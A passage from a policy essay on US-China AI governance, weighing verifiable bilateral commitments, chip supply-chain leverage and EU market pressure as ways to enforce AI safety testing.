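The United States and China have begun to talk about such limits. Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". According to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, he gave no details, and the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this.

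So far, then, there is a channel for talking and no published rule that either side could break. But a two-sided bargain has an advantage over listing, because each government can punish the other directly by dropping its own restraint. Cheating is unattractive if

chance of detection × cost of the other side's response > gain from cheating

Suppose a secret training run is worth $20 billion to a government, and the other side's response would cost that government $50 billion if the run were detected. The government should then comply if the chance of detection is above 40%. But if it believes the run would give it a permanent military lead, no plausible response would be large enough to deter it.

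The best commitments to start with are therefore those that the other side can check:

| Commitment | How the other side could check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Do not publish the weights of models that fail an agreed test for biological weapons | Download the models and test them | Restricts Chinese developers more, since they publish the best open models |
| Report training runs above a set size | Chip purchases, electricity use, satellite images, intelligence | A developer can spread a run over several sites |
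| Warn each other of serious incidents | Compare reports with incidents that become public | Neither side can see what the other keeps quiet |
| Protect the weights of the most capable models | Limited visits by agreed experts | Visitors could learn how to steal them |

The United States and China could also restrain other countries together. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union met secretly in London with several other suppliers and agreed on common conditions for nuclear exports. They were Cold War rivals, but both preferred a world with fewer nuclear powers. Washington and Beijing might similarly agree not to supply chips or model weights to developers whose governments do not supervise them at all.

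A bargain of this kind could replace listing for the two leading states, but it would do little for other countries. A hospital in Kenya, for example, would get no warning if the incident channel connected only the two governments. The commitments would also cover what each government feared from the other, such as a military advantage, and might leave out harms that mainly affect third countries. Neither government would learn whether the other's regulator could find a fault in a model, which peer evaluation is meant to test.

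### Could chips or markets force the issue?

Several smaller states control parts of the chip supply chain that the leaders depend on. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. In theory, the Netherlands and Taiwan could refuse to supply any country that failed an AI audit.

The Netherlands has already restricted exports of ASML's machines to China, largely at American urging. But the Netherlands and Taiwan cannot credibly threaten to cut off the United States, because ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives the US government legal power over their sale, and Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter an invasion. Chip controls can therefore help the United States put pressure on China, but they cannot make both countries submit to the same evaluation.

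A large market, above all the European Union's, has a better chance of getting foreign developers to comply. Suppose an American developer earns $40 billion a year, $8 billion of it in Europe, and European testing rules cost it $500 million a year. It will complain but comply. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or $1.2 billion in this example. The United States can retaliate here too. In August 2025 Trump threatened countries that tax or regulate American technology companies with new tariffs and limits on exports of American chips. European officials have to weigh safer models against tariffs on car exports and a shortage of chips for Europe's data centres.

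Market pressure also acts on companies more than on their governments. If OpenAI or a Chinese rival met the European requirements, Europe would have no reason to exclude it for having a weak home regulator. The EU treated Garuda this way when it readmitted the airline before it trusted Indonesia's aviation authority as a whole. Approving companies individually could make the models sold in Europe safer without anyone having to list a superpower. But the Commission would have to examine every important foreign model itself, and it would have no power over a model that a company trained in Texas or Hangzhou and used only inside its own laboratory.
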